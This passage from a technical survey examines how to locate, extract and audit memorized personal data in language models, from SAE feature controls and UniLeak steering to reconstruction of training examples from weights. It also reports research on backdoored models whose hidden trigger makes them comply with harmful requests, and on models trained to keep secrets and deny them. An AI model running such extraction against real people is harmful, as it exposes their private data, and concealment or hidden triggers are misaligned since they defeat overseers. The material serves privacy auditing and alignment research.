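| Llama, layer 8, names | −4.565 | −1.967 | 2.32 | 14 of 20 |
| Llama, layer 16, names | −1.060 | −0.001 | 1,995 | 0 of 20 |

For names at layer 20 of Gemma, the selectivity is 2.805/7.524, or 0.37. Reversing the chosen feature cut the typical probability of a name's tokens to about 6% of its former value, which would look like a success without a control. The random directions cut it to about 0.05% and had a larger effect than the chosen feature on all 50 records. Reversing the chosen feature also lowered the model's accuracy on three question-answering tests by 14 to 26 points, so it disrupted much more than the writing of names.

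A random direction may push the activations into a state that never occurs in normal use, and so do unusual damage. To check for this, Lee and colleagues replaced the random directions with those of 20 other features from the same SAE. In Gemma, all 20 still had a stronger effect than the chosen feature. The Llama feature at layer 8 failed this control too, because its effect was stronger than that of the random directions but weaker than that of 14 of the 20 features. The selection procedure had also chosen this feature for IDs, phone numbers and email addresses, so it could hardly be specific to names.

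The only success was for names at layer 16 of Llama. Reversing the feature cut the typical probability of a name's tokens to about 35% of its former value, while random directions and the other 20 features had almost no effect. The result held in all nine formats, including a Korean label and a JSON file, and accuracy on the three question-answering tests changed by at most one point. The feature's effect was 1,995 times that of random directions, but the exact figure means little because the random effect was almost too small to measure. Elsewhere in the study, a feature for patient IDs had a selectivity of 115 but lowered the log probability by only 0.014. A high ratio is therefore useful only if the effect also reaches a minimum size.

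Even the successful feature may have nothing to do with memorization. The models could not have memorized the test's names, IDs, phone numbers and email addresses from the fine-tuning data, because none of them occurred there. The feature seems to help Llama write patients' names in general. Switching it off might well make "Ada Renner" less probable in a medical note, but this would not show that the feature stores anything about her. To test for a stored record, an inspector would need to use the same controls and also train half of the models on data that includes the test values and the other half on data that omits them.

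SAEs can also miss part of the information. Those in the study reproduced more than 98.8% of the variation in activations overall, but their error at personal-data tokens reached 39% in the deepest Llama layer the researchers examined. An inspector should measure this error at the digits of Ada Renner's code before concluding that no feature corresponds to the code.

Lee and colleagues then tried choosing features by how often they were active just before the personal data. They removed each one and measured how much of the model's preference for the true value over an alternative remained. Of 150 features tested where there was a noticeable preference, removing 146 of them left between half and double the preference that remained after removing a random direction. This range is so wide that if removing a feature left 60% of the preference and removing a random direction left all of it, the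 ratio of 0.6 would still count as no different from random. The study therefore rules out single features that carry most of the effect, but not ones that carry a modest part.

The strong preference for the true email address that Lee and colleagues interpret as memorization is more likely the result of guessing. Their program built each address from the patient's name, and those addresses were not in the fine-tuning data.

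### The dispute over how local memorization is

Poor localization results can mean that the methods are inaccurate or that the record isn't confined to a small part of the network. Researchers disagree about how much each explanation matters.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that they could change a fact in a language model by editing weights outside the location that localization methods had identified. This can happen because every layer adds to the residual stream. If a neuron in layer 5 adds 2 units to the score of the digit 3, an editor can make a neuron in layer 20 subtract 2 units. The output then looks as if the first neuron had been removed, although its weights are unchanged. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence about where a record was stored. The original contribution could also reappear if later training altered the neuron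 in layer 20.

Unlearning research has run into the same problem. Some unlearning methods change only selected weights, on the assumption that finding and changing those weights effectively removes unwanted knowledge. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments on these methods and concluded that the assumption does not hold.

Image models provide similar evidence. *Finding DoRI* brought back the photographs with slightly altered prompt representations, which worked from many different starting points and along different paths through the network. The photographs therefore did not depend only on the neurons switched off in the earlier search.

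In Dentan and colleagues' account, certain tokens in the prompt trigger the recall of long text passages. At those positions, the model's lower layers encode a few influential tokens of the continuation, and its general language ability fills in the rest. This account fits Ada Renner's code less well, because general language ability can't supply random digits. The network must have retained something about each digit, though not necessarily in one place.

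On the other side of the dispute, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) found in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that the choice of localization method matters a great deal. Methods that trace effects on the output can select parts that only pass a fact along or put it into words. The researchers instead identified the components that look up facts about a subject, and changed only those. This gave a better balance between removing facts and preserving general ability than output tracing or no localization did. The removal also held up better against rephrased questions and attempts to reteach the facts. These experiments used general facts, which many training texts repeat, so the result may not carry over to a code that appears in a single letter.

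LACUNA's oracle supports the same reply, at least for email addresses. When their location was certain, a simple method removed the addresses more durably than more elaborate methods that missed the location. The localization methods in the negative studies may therefore have chosen the wrong weights, in which case the results do not show that changing the right ones would have been useless.

But the oracle could erase the forget set with little risk to the retain set because Boglioni and colleagues had kept the two in separate weights from the start. Ordinary training provides no such separation, and Chang and colleagues' deletion test suggests that memorized passages share many neurons. Accurate localization probably helps removal, but researchers have not shown that present methods can isolate one person's record in an ordinary model. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that this may not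 always be possible, and suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training instead of searching for it afterwards.

### A minimum protocol

A set of neurons can predict what a model will do without being the only neurons that could. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, using sparse probes, which select as few neurons as possible, to predict when a model will answer falsely. In a Gemma model with 348,160 MLP neurons, the probes for three sets of questions selected 22 neurons in total. Nineteen of these correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe had left out. When the researchers repeated the selection on resampled data, the average overlap between the selected sets was only 0.45 to 0.69.

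Switching off the nine neurons selected in one run lowered the model's accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. The first drop was statistically significant, but the test compared the altered model with the intact one, not with the random control. An inspector should test the difference between the two drops.

For Ada Renner's code, a claim about location should pass at least these checks:

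1. **Held-out records and prompts.** The inspector chooses the method, the number of neurons and the strength of the intervention on some planted codes, then tests them on others. Locating Ada Renner's own code requires her record, so the prompts have to be split instead. If the letter's sentence served to find the neurons, the test uses the invoice's wording and a question in German.
2. **Random controls.** The inspector repeats the intervention on many random sets of neurons from the same layers with similar activations. For an SAE feature, the controls include random directions and other features, all at the same strength. The report gives the effects themselves as well as their ratio.
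3. **Overlap with other records.** The inspector locates several other customers' codes in the same way and counts the shared neurons. Two random sets of 20 out of 131,072 would almost never have a neuron in common. If the sets for two customers share 15, those neurons probably help to write customer codes in general. The inspector also switches off Ada Renner's neurons and checks whether the model still recalls the other codes.
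4. **Side effects.** The inspector measures the loss on letters that were not in the training data and runs a few general tests. One useful test is to put 593027 in the prompt and ask the model to repeat it. If it no longer can, the intervention has damaged its ability to write the digits, and the fall in leakage says little about memory.

With invented numbers, a good result for 20 located neurons might look like this:

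| Neurons switched off | Probability of 593027 | Average probability of other memorized codes | Loss on held-out letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 50% | 3.00 |
| The 20 located neurons | 0.5% | 47% | 3.01 |
| 20 matched random neurons, average of 99 sets | 44% | 46% | 3.02 |

The log probability of Ada Renner's code falls by 4.66 with the located neurons and by 0.19 with the random ones, a selectivity of about 25. If none of the 99 random sets has as strong an effect as the located neurons, p is 1/100. The other codes and the held-out letters hardly change, so the effect is largely specific to her code. However, these neurons may still respond only to her name. If the model can no longer produce her postal code either, the digits of the customer code probably depend on weights elsewhere.

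## Searching for personal data that nobody has listed

The tests described so far all start from a known record, such as Ada Renner's code. An auditor who receives only a finished model may have no list of records to test, and even the company may not know of everyone its letters mention.

An inspector who doesn't know the name has no text to run through the model, and so can't probe activations or trace recall. Comparing the code with decoys also requires knowing the code. Suppose the inspector finds the name "Ada Renner" in a telephone directory and ranks all million codes by their probability after it. Some code will come first even if the model has memorized none of them. A code that stands out only after her name would be a clue, but to find it the inspector would have had to guess the name, the sentence and the type of data.

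Researchers have tried several searches that need no such guess:

| Search | What it needs besides the weights | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Steered generation | The training data, to check the output | Names, addresses and numbers, some of them real |
| Reconstruction from weights | A small network and a rough idea of what the data looks like | Training examples, so far mostly small images |
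| Comparison with the base model | The base model and a large sample of ordinary text | Topics and behaviours that fine-tuning added |
| Loss curvature | About 20 million tokens of text | Directions in the weights that memorized text uses more than other text |

Only generation and reconstruction can produce a person's data. The other two give signs that the model has stored something.

### Generating personal data with UniLeak

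The simplest search lets the model write freely and collects whatever looks like personal data. Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models*, make such data more frequent by adding a vector to the model's activations. (PII stands for personally identifiable information.) Their method, UniLeak, requires the weights but no training data and no list of real people:

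1. **Generate.** The model writes 200,000 texts of 256 tokens each. It starts either from the marker that opens every text or from about 20 single-token prompts that an earlier attack, Private Investigator, selects because they tend to elicit personal data.
2. **Tag.** Pattern-matching rules mark the email addresses and phone numbers, and a language tool marks the names of people. These taggers recognise the type of data but can't tell whether an address is real.
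3. **Optimize.** For one type of data, gradient descent finds a vector for each layer that makes the tagged tokens more probable.
4. **Generate again.** The model writes another 200,000 texts with the vectors added to its residual stream.

The optimization minimizes

loss(v) = −Σ ln P(token | earlier text, v added), summed over the tagged tokens only

If the model writes "The customer code of Tom Hale is 590418" and the tagger marks the code, only the six digits count. In one test, counting all tokens produced 391 fewer real names, perhaps because the vectors adapted to the particular texts.

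UniLeak adds the vectors only at the first token, and attention can carry their effect to all later positions. Adding them at every position made the text incoherent. In one model, a single vector at the lowest layer did about as well as vectors at all layers.

They tested three models, GPT-Neo with 125 million weights, Phi-2 and Llama 3 8B, after fine-tuning each on emails from Enron or from the mailing lists of the World Wide Web Consortium (the TREC collection). The number of different items that matched the training data rose in 27 of 36 comparisons, but some of the losses were large:

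| Model and emails | Data | Start of text | Without UniLeak | With UniLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, Enron | Phone numbers | Selected prompts | 2,849 | 3,953 |
| Llama 3, Enron | Names | Selected prompts | 38,411 | 51,810 |
| GPT-Neo, TREC | Email addresses | Opening marker | 716 | 729 |
| GPT-Neo, Enron | Email addresses | Selected prompts | 2,363 | 2,152 |
| Llama 3, Enron | Email addresses | Opening marker | 7,944 | 4,472 |
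| Llama 3, TREC | Email addresses | Selected prompts | 3,840 | 273 |

A gain of 13 addresses means little, because two existing attacks that the researchers consider functionally similar differed by 65 on the same GPT-Neo model, finding 651 and 716 email addresses. But for phone numbers in Phi-2, those two attacks found 2,329 and 2,299, and adding the vectors to the second attack raised its count to 3,506. That gain is too large to be an accident of sampling, though an inspector should still repeat the test with random vectors of the same length.

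Steered and unsteered runs also find partly different records. In Phi-2, each method recovered some phone numbers that no other method did, so an audit should combine the methods.

The direction seems to promote email addresses in general, real or invented, much as the SAE feature in the medical-notes experiment promoted patients' names. It doesn't contain anybody's data. Marchyok and colleagues varied how much of the tagged data in step 3 came from the training emails, and more real data did not consistently help. The best result came when only 25% was real. Logit lens readings also fit this explanation. In Phi-2, name tokens began to gain probability at about layer 20 with or without the vectors, and the vectors only strengthened the rise in the later layers.

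Subtracting the vectors instead of adding them can serve as a defence. With subtraction, GPT-Neo generated 18,089 real names from the Enron emails, down from 21,651. That drop of 3,562, only 16%, was the largest in any test where the text remained readable. With the selected prompts, subtraction removed all the Enron email addresses and phone numbers, but the output degenerated. Subtraction also doesn't change the weights, so anyone who has them can leave it out.

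### Why a hit still has to be checked

UniLeak can run without the training data, but the counts in the table required it. Language models often invent plausible email addresses and phone numbers, so Marchyok and colleagues counted only the addresses and numbers the model produced that also appeared in the training emails.

Even a match may be a coincidence. Suppose the company has 20,000 customers, and a model that has memorized nothing writes 200,000 random six-digit codes. About 3,600 of the customers' codes will appear in the output by chance. The inspector should count a match only when a code appears next to its owner's name. A random code next to Ada Renner's name has only a one-in-a-million chance of being hers.

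Names are even easier to match by chance. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-Neo on the TREC emails with differential privacy, which adds noise to training to limit how much any one example can affect the weights. Without steering, the number of real email addresses fell from 716 to 25 and phone numbers from 135 to zero, but names fell only from 4,017 to 3,376. Many of the matching names were probably common ones, or appeared in so many emails that limiting the effect of each email made little difference.

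An auditor who cannot see the training data can still collect pairs of names and codes, compute how much more probable each pair is in the fine-tuned model than in its base model, and send the highest-scoring pairs to the company. The company can then say whether each pair is in the training data without handing over its customer list. The company can also plant canaries, which are fake codes added to the training data, without telling the auditor what they are. If the search finds 12 of 100 planted codes, it has probably missed most real codes that appear in the data a similar number of times.

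### Reconstructing examples from the weights alone

Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, recovered training images without asking a network to generate anything. Their networks were classifiers, which sorted small photographs into animals and vehicles or handwritten digits into odd and even. If training continues long after such a network has classified every example correctly, the weights θ approach a direction in which

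θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0

Here Φ(θ; x) is the network's output for input x, yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the class of example i, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The weights are a weighted sum of the gradients at the training examples. This equation is one of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for finding the smallest weights that classify every example with a margin of at least 1. λ is zero for any example with a larger margin, so only the examples closest to the boundary between the classes contribute to the sum, and the method can recover only those.

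The attacker knows θ but not the examples. Starting from random images and random values of λ, the attacker adjusts both to minimize

‖θ − Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)‖²

plus penalties for negative λ and for impossible pixel values. There is one equation for each weight and one unknown for each pixel value. The main network for photographs had about 4.1 million weights and 500 training images of 3,072 numbers each, or 1.5 million numbers in all, so there were more equations than numbers to recover.

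Haim and colleagues recovered dozens of images that were noisy but clearly recognisable. To find them, they produced 100,000 candidates in 100 runs and compared them with the training images. An auditor without those images would have to decide which candidates were real. Reconstruction also became harder as the number of training images grew. *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) extended the method to more than two classes and to training sets ten times larger. According to *ImpMIA*, attacks of this kind were still limited to a few thousand examples in 2025, and mostly to simple networks.

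*Mnemonist* (Shamsabadi, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) gives the attacker far more information. The attacker knows the initial weights, the training settings and all but one of the 10,001 training images. To recover the missing image, the attacker trains 40,000 similar classifiers, each on the 10,000 known images plus a different public one. Another network then learns to reconstruct the added image from a classifier's weights. The classifiers have four layers and a width of only ten neurons.

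The quality of the reconstruction depended on the function that each neuron applies to its input. With a smooth function, the reconstruction error was about 0.03. With the common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.29 depending on the initial weights. People can confidently match a reconstruction to its original when the error is below 0.15. The results differ because a gradient step adds a scaled copy of the image to a first-layer neuron's weights when the neuron is active, but adds nothing when ReLU has set the neuron to zero. Mnemonist finds and ignores the neurons whose weights contain no information about the missing image. It can therefore localize a record whose content the attacker doesn't know, but only because the attacker knows every other record. Shamsabadi and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker may be unrealistic and use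 the attack to measure how much the weights could reveal.

### When the weights determine the data

Images that satisfy the KKT condition aren't necessarily the training images. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves that infinitely many false training sets can satisfy it equally well. For example, suppose a simple classifier's output is θ · x, its weights are (0.5, 0.5), and all its training examples belong to one class. The gradient at x is then x itself. One training example at (1, 1) with λ = 0.5 accounts for the weights exactly. So do two examples at (2, 0) and (0, 2) with λ = 0.25 each. The classifier's output is 1 for all three examples, so both sets satisfy the condition and you can't tell from the weights alone which set is real.

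The same kind of splitting works in ReLU networks as long as the new points activate the same neurons as the original. If the training data doesn't vary in every direction, the false examples can lie arbitrarily far from the real ones. In an experiment with 500 artificial examples, searches from different starting points reached nearly the same objective value, between 330 and 332, but their results varied widely in distance from the real data. When the researchers shifted all pixel values by a secret amount before training, reconstruction got worse, and with a large shift it failed. Attackers therefore need some prior knowledge of the data, such as the range of pixel values that Haim and colleagues used.

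The two papers also differ on the effect of longer training. Haim and colleagues found that it improved their reconstructions, while Refael and colleagues proved that a network closer to the KKT condition allows more false solutions. Both can be true because Haim and colleagues' attack used a known pixel range, which ruled out many false solutions.

The weights of some other networks do determine the training data. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reconstruction*, studied two-layer networks whose neurons raise their input to a fixed power. With the first power, the KKT equations determine only a weighted sum of the examples, and with the second, only a weighted sum of products of their coordinates. With the third power or higher, they almost always determine each example that contributes to the weights, provided the network has enough neurons. This is because the gradients of such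 a network are curved, so splitting an example changes their sum. But for third powers and inputs of d numbers, the proof requires at least d(d + 1)/2 neurons, which is 4.7 million for one of the small photographs.

*A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (Iurada, Bombari and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler rule of thumb. The researchers analysed two-layer networks in which training changes only the second layer and the first keeps its random initial weights. With n examples of d numbers each, such a network can fit the labels once it has about n trainable weights, but recovering the examples takes many more than d × n weights. For 100 photographs, d × n is about 307,000, and the researchers recovered all 100 with ten times that many weights. The method also worked on small versions of other designs, including deep residual networks.

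Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, proved that the same approach recovers approximate copies if the network is wide enough. Their algorithm uses both the initial and the trained weights. If the data varies in only r directions, the required width depends on r instead of d. The change in the first layer's weights during training then approximately reveals those directions.

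### Why language models are still out of reach

The newest of these results, from May 2026, still concerns artificial data and small photographs. Haim and colleagues left text to future work in 2022, and Refael and colleagues left large language models to future work in 2025. There are several obstacles to extending this work to text.

The first problem is the number of unknowns. Large language models usually train on hundreds of tokens for every weight, so the weights supply far too few equations to recover all the text. Recovering fine-tuning text is less hopeless. Suppose the company fine-tunes a model with 7 billion weights on letters of 200 tokens, with each token represented by 4,096 numbers. Each letter then has 819,200 unknowns, and about 8,500 letters have as many unknowns as the model has weights. The rule of thumb requires many more weights than unknowns, so by this count it might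 be feasible to recover a few hundred letters. The count may be too strict, since a token is one choice from a fixed vocabulary and carries much less information than 4,096 free numbers.

The mathematics doesn't fit language models well either. The KKT result assumes a classifier trained far beyond the point where it gets every example right, whereas a language model usually sees most of its text only a few times and never predicts all of it correctly. The result also excludes skip connections, which let a layer add to a running vector instead of replacing it, and a transformer's residual stream consists of these connections. Finally, the search improves an image by changing each pixel slightly, but a character of text, such as the digit 3, can't be changed slightly.

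A first success is probably most likely with a fine-tuned model whose base model is public, because the base model provides the initial weights. For now, nobody could recover Ada Renner's letter from a large language model this way.

### What changed since the base model

The base model is also the starting point for a less ambitious search. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract each matrix of the base model from the matching one in the fine-tuned model and split the difference by singular value decomposition:

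W(fine-tuned) − W(base) = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term makes the matrix respond to the direction v in its input by adding the direction u to the residual stream, with strength σ. The terms are ordered from strongest to weakest, so the first few describe the largest changes that fine-tuning made. In each layer, the researchers keep the top 20 terms for each of the two matrices that write to the residual stream, one in the attention block and one in the MLP.

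The vectors come from the weights alone, but they are only lists of numbers. To find out what they represent, the researchers run a large sample of ordinary chatbot conversations through the model and record how closely the activations align with each u. Then they read the conversations with the highest and lowest values. (Tools that describe activations in words could offer another way to interpret the directions.)

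The method works well for prominent behaviours. Some models had a hidden trigger phrase that made them comply with harmful requests. After measuring the normal range for each direction, the researchers detected 56% to 100% of responses to prompts with the trigger, depending on the type of model and trigger. About 1% or fewer of ordinary conversations caused false alarms. In models that developers had trained to suppress a topic, the method flagged 36% to 95% of responses to questions about it. Changing the activations along these directions also restored 77% of one such model's original performance on a test of hazardous biology.

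In popular chat models, the extreme conversations reflected some topics that fine-tuning had emphasized. OLMo's extreme conversations were often about marketing or prompts for the image generator Midjourney. OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, and the researchers traced both topics to one collection of shared chatbot conversations. "Midjourney" appeared in 1.6% of the extreme conversations but 0.1% of the fine-tuning data, so the extreme conversations are not a proportional sample of what the model learned.

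For a model fine-tuned on the company's correspondence, this search might reveal that the data consisted of business letters with customer codes, which would be useful to an auditor whom the company had told otherwise. It probably wouldn't reveal Ada Renner. Thousands of letters share a format, but each contains only one customer's code, so the changes specific to her are probably far too weak to reach the top 20. The method can also detect only what occurs in the sample of conversations, and hardly any sample of ordinary text would mention her. Some conversation always has the highest value for a direction, even if fine-tuning stored nothing unusual, so the inspector should also read the conversations with the most extreme values for random directions, for comparison.

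### Separating memorization by loss curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, look for memorization in general rather than for particular records. Loss curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. For a memorized text, the curvature tends to be high in a few directions, because small changes to the weights disrupt recall. But these directions differ between texts, so the high curvature almost disappears when averaged over many texts.

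Suppose 1,000 texts all depend on one direction, each with a curvature of 2, and one of those texts, a memorized letter, also depends on a second direction with a curvature of 100. Averaged over all 1,000 texts, the curvature is 2 in the shared direction but only 0.1 in the letter's direction. The directions that memorization uses are therefore among the flattest when curvature is averaged over a large sample of text.

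Computing the full curvature of a large model is impractical, so the researchers approximate it for one weight matrix at a time:

curvature of W ≈ G ⊗ A, where A = average of aaᵀ and G = average of ggᵀ

Here a is the vector of activations entering the weight matrix W, g is the gradient of the loss at its output, and ⊗ combines the two averages, A and G, into one large matrix. The characteristic directions (eigenvectors) of A and G split W into components that can be ranked from high to low curvature. The researchers computed the averages from about 20 million tokens of text similar to the training data, so the method does not rely on the weights alone. It needs no labels showing which text the model has memorized, although the researchers used such labels to choose which layers to edit.

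Merullo and colleagues ranked components by curvature and removed the flattest ones from three layers of OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion weights. The share of memorized passages that the model reproduced exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, and the share of famous quotations fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A competing method, trained on a list of memorized passages, reduced the reproduction of similar passages to 6.0% but of the quotations only to 60.0%. The curvature method is therefore better at suppressing memorized text that nobody has listed. They don't claim to have removed the memories completely, and expect that further training could bring some back.

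The flat components also serve other purposes. After the edit, the model kept only 66% to 74% of its performance on mathematics and 74% to 86% on questions it had to answer from memory, but almost all of its performance on logical reasoning. Common facts survived better than rare ones. Accuracy on questions about who heads a company, one of the least frequent types of fact in the test, fell by 78%. A customer code that appears in a single letter would probably be lost at least as easily.

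None of the components contains a readable record, and they only partly separate even memorized text as a whole from other text. At one layer, the flatter half of the directions responded 23% more strongly to memorized passages than to others. Curvature measurements in image generators have a similar limit. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measures the curvature of the loss with respect to the input instead of the weights. This curvature begins to differ between training images and new ones at the point in training when the model starts to memorize. But the curvature at a single image does not show how often the model has copied that image.

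An inspector could still use the edit to screen the output of a search like UniLeak. The inspector would run each generated letter through the original and edited models, and the company would first check the letters whose names and codes lost the most probability. Because the edit also damages arithmetic, it may make numbers less probable whether or not the model has memorized them. The inspector would therefore have to compare how much probability each generated code loses with how much invented codes lose in the same letter.

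## What tools for auditing model behaviour can say about stored data

Several recent tools describe a language model's internals in ordinary sentences. An inspector could apply one to a model's activations and search the output for names and numbers, without needing a list of customers or training a probe. But researchers developed these tools mainly for alignment audits, which look for hidden goals, biases or habits that a model picked up in training.

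A planted habit is easier to find than a stored record because it affects many outputs. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents 56 models, each built with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or secret loyalty to a country. Asking the models directly doesn't reveal these behaviours. But loyalty to a country may affect answers about trade, history or war, and an auditor can succeed by describing the habit in rough terms. Ada Renner's code, however, may affect only what the model writes after her name, and a description of it is useless unless all six digits are right.

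### Models that keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. Some models give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", that never appears in their training data. Others give advice that fits a user of one gender but deny knowing the user's gender. A third group follows an encoded instruction in the prompt but won't reveal the instruction, so that secret isn't stored in the weights.

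A smaller language model then had to guess the secret from a reply and the output of one tool. The most effective tools needed no access to the internals. The researchers wrote the beginning of the reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the audited model continue, or they had it write the user's next message. These methods revealed the gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time, but they revealed the secret word much less often.

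Readings from the logit lens and from SAE features also helped, though less. The same readings from the models before fine-tuning did not help, except that the original model could already decode some of the instructions. Cywiński and colleagues explain the weaker results by noting that a model can refuse to reveal a secret without using it, so the secret may be missing from the activations when the model refuses.

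A chatbot that refuses to give out customer data may likewise never compute 593027 while refusing. The inspector should instead read its activations while it continues the sentence from the letter, and can make it do so by starting its reply with "The customer code of Ada Renner is". This is also the ordinary test of recall.

A practice model can also give misleading results. In an earlier draft of the study, the researchers trained the word and gender models without mixing in unrelated conversations. This narrow training biased the activations towards the secret word, so internal readings revealed it unrealistically well. If the company tests a tool on planted codes, it should therefore mix them with as much other text as the real letters had around them.

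### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to inspect. To ask about Ada Renner, an inspector would run the inspected model on "My name is Ada Renner" and save its activations from a middle layer. The oracle then receives a prompt with one placeholder for each saved activation, followed by a question such as "What is this person's customer code?" After the oracle's second layer, the software adds each saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

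h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h, so activations from any layer have a comparable strength. The oracle has already trained on about a million examples. In most of them, it has to predict the words just before or after the place the activations came from. Others are questions about instructions given to a chatbot, or yes/no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive.

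The oracles never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, but they could still name some of what fine-tuning had taught:

| What the oracle had to name | Correct | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A secret word | 21% | 4% for the best earlier internal method |
| An encoded instruction | 59% | 52% for the best earlier internal method |
| A fact about an invented person, open models | About 14% | About 5% for an untrained copy |
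| A fact about an invented person, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 35% | Similar with less varied training |

The 100 invented people are the closest match in these tests to a record like Ada Renner's. Each had six details, such as a country of origin and a favourite food. Karvonen and colleagues shuffled the details so that they could not be guessed from a name, then fine-tuned the models on 500 biographies and interviews per person. The oracle received activations from a sentence that contained only the person's name.

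The oracles' 14% accuracy shows that they extract something, since a particular detail often applied to only three to five of the 100 people. But the fine-tuned models gave the right answer more than 80% of the time when the researchers asked them directly. The models had also been trained on each person's details 1,500 times, in three passes through 500 texts, and the answers were familiar words like "pizza", whereas Ada Renner's code is a random number that appears in a single letter.

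The oracles also tend to give an answer when they can't determine the correct one. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) made the answers more specific and reduced false details by improving the training questions and supplying activations from five neighbouring layers, but the oracles still frequently invented answers. The researchers filtered the answers by asking for each secret word ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. Of the answers the filter kept, 94.3% were correct, compared with 46.6% without it, but only 19.4% of cases passed. Out of 1,000 cases, the filter would keep 194 answers, 183 of them correct, and discard about 283 correct answers.

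An inspector could ask for Ada Renner's code ten times in the same way. If the answers agreed, that would show they aren't random noise, but an oracle can also repeat the same wrong guess. Yes/no questions need a different precaution, because some oracles answer "No" to almost everything. On a test for flattery, an oracle's answers were right 50% of the time, which is no better than chance, but the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" had an AUC of 0.83. An inspector who asks whether the activations contain a customer code has to compare the score for "Yes" with the scores for other customers' names.

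### Whose knowledge the description contains

A correct description may not come from anything the inspected model has stored. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, raise two objections to verbalizers, their term for language models that turn activations into text. A verbalizer may reconstruct the prompt from the activations and answer from that, or it may answer from its own general knowledge.

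To test the first possibility, the researchers used questions from earlier evaluations of verbalizers, such as which currency a country uses. Llama models trained as verbalizers answered 64% correctly on average, as did the same model given only the original text and no activations. A second model, Ministral, did better with the text alone (68%) than as a verbalizer (61%). The researchers then trained another model to recover the text from the activations. Answers based on the recovered text were about as accurate as the verbalizer's on most of the tasks, so good results on these tasks are weak evidence about what the inspected model adds to the text.

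For the second possibility, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on invented people, the dataset that Karvonen and colleagues later imitated. In one version the details fit stereotypes about the names, in another the researchers shuffled them, and in a third both the people and the details were made up. The verbalizer had not trained on any of these people. Its accuracy was:

| Details | Food | Music | Sport | Board game |
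|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the name | 19% | 33% | 29% | 42% |
| Shuffled | 3% | 6% | 8% | 1% |
| Made-up words | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With shuffled details, the answers matched the stereotypes better than they matched what the inspected model had learned, so the verbalizer was apparently inferring them from the name. The verbalizers failed on made-up words even though the activations contained relevant information. In a further test with up to ten possible answers per question, simple probes averaged 25%, compared with 10% by chance, while verbalizers still scored zero, even after the researchers had trained one of them on texts about the same kind of made-up people.

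Results from activation oracles partly answer this objection. Karvonen and colleagues used the shuffled version, so the names gave no clue to the answers, and they had not trained their oracles on text about these people. The oracles' above-chance accuracy must therefore have come from the activations. The researchers also argue that the low scores may reflect weak storage, because the fine-tuned models' own scores fell from over 80% to about 55% when they rephrased the questions to require a yes or no. In two of the model families, the oracles did better on these yes/no questions than the models whose activations they read.

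More varied training therefore seems to help, but the reply does not address made-up words. Ada Renner's code is an intermediate case, because a verbalizer can produce all ten digits but is unlikely to have learned the order in which her code uses them. If it has learned that the company's codes begin with 59, it could write those two digits and make up the other four.

### Natural language autoencoders

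A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a description without waiting for a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the inspected model. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation. Training rewards both for making the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² small. The researchers report the quality as

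variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error when always guessing the mean activation)

The autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8. The two copies start by imitating summaries that another model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote of ordinary texts, because they might otherwise develop a private code.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses these autoencoders to audit models before release. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. That led the researchers to training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer. An inspector could similarly use recurring themes in the descriptions to decide which part of the training data to search.

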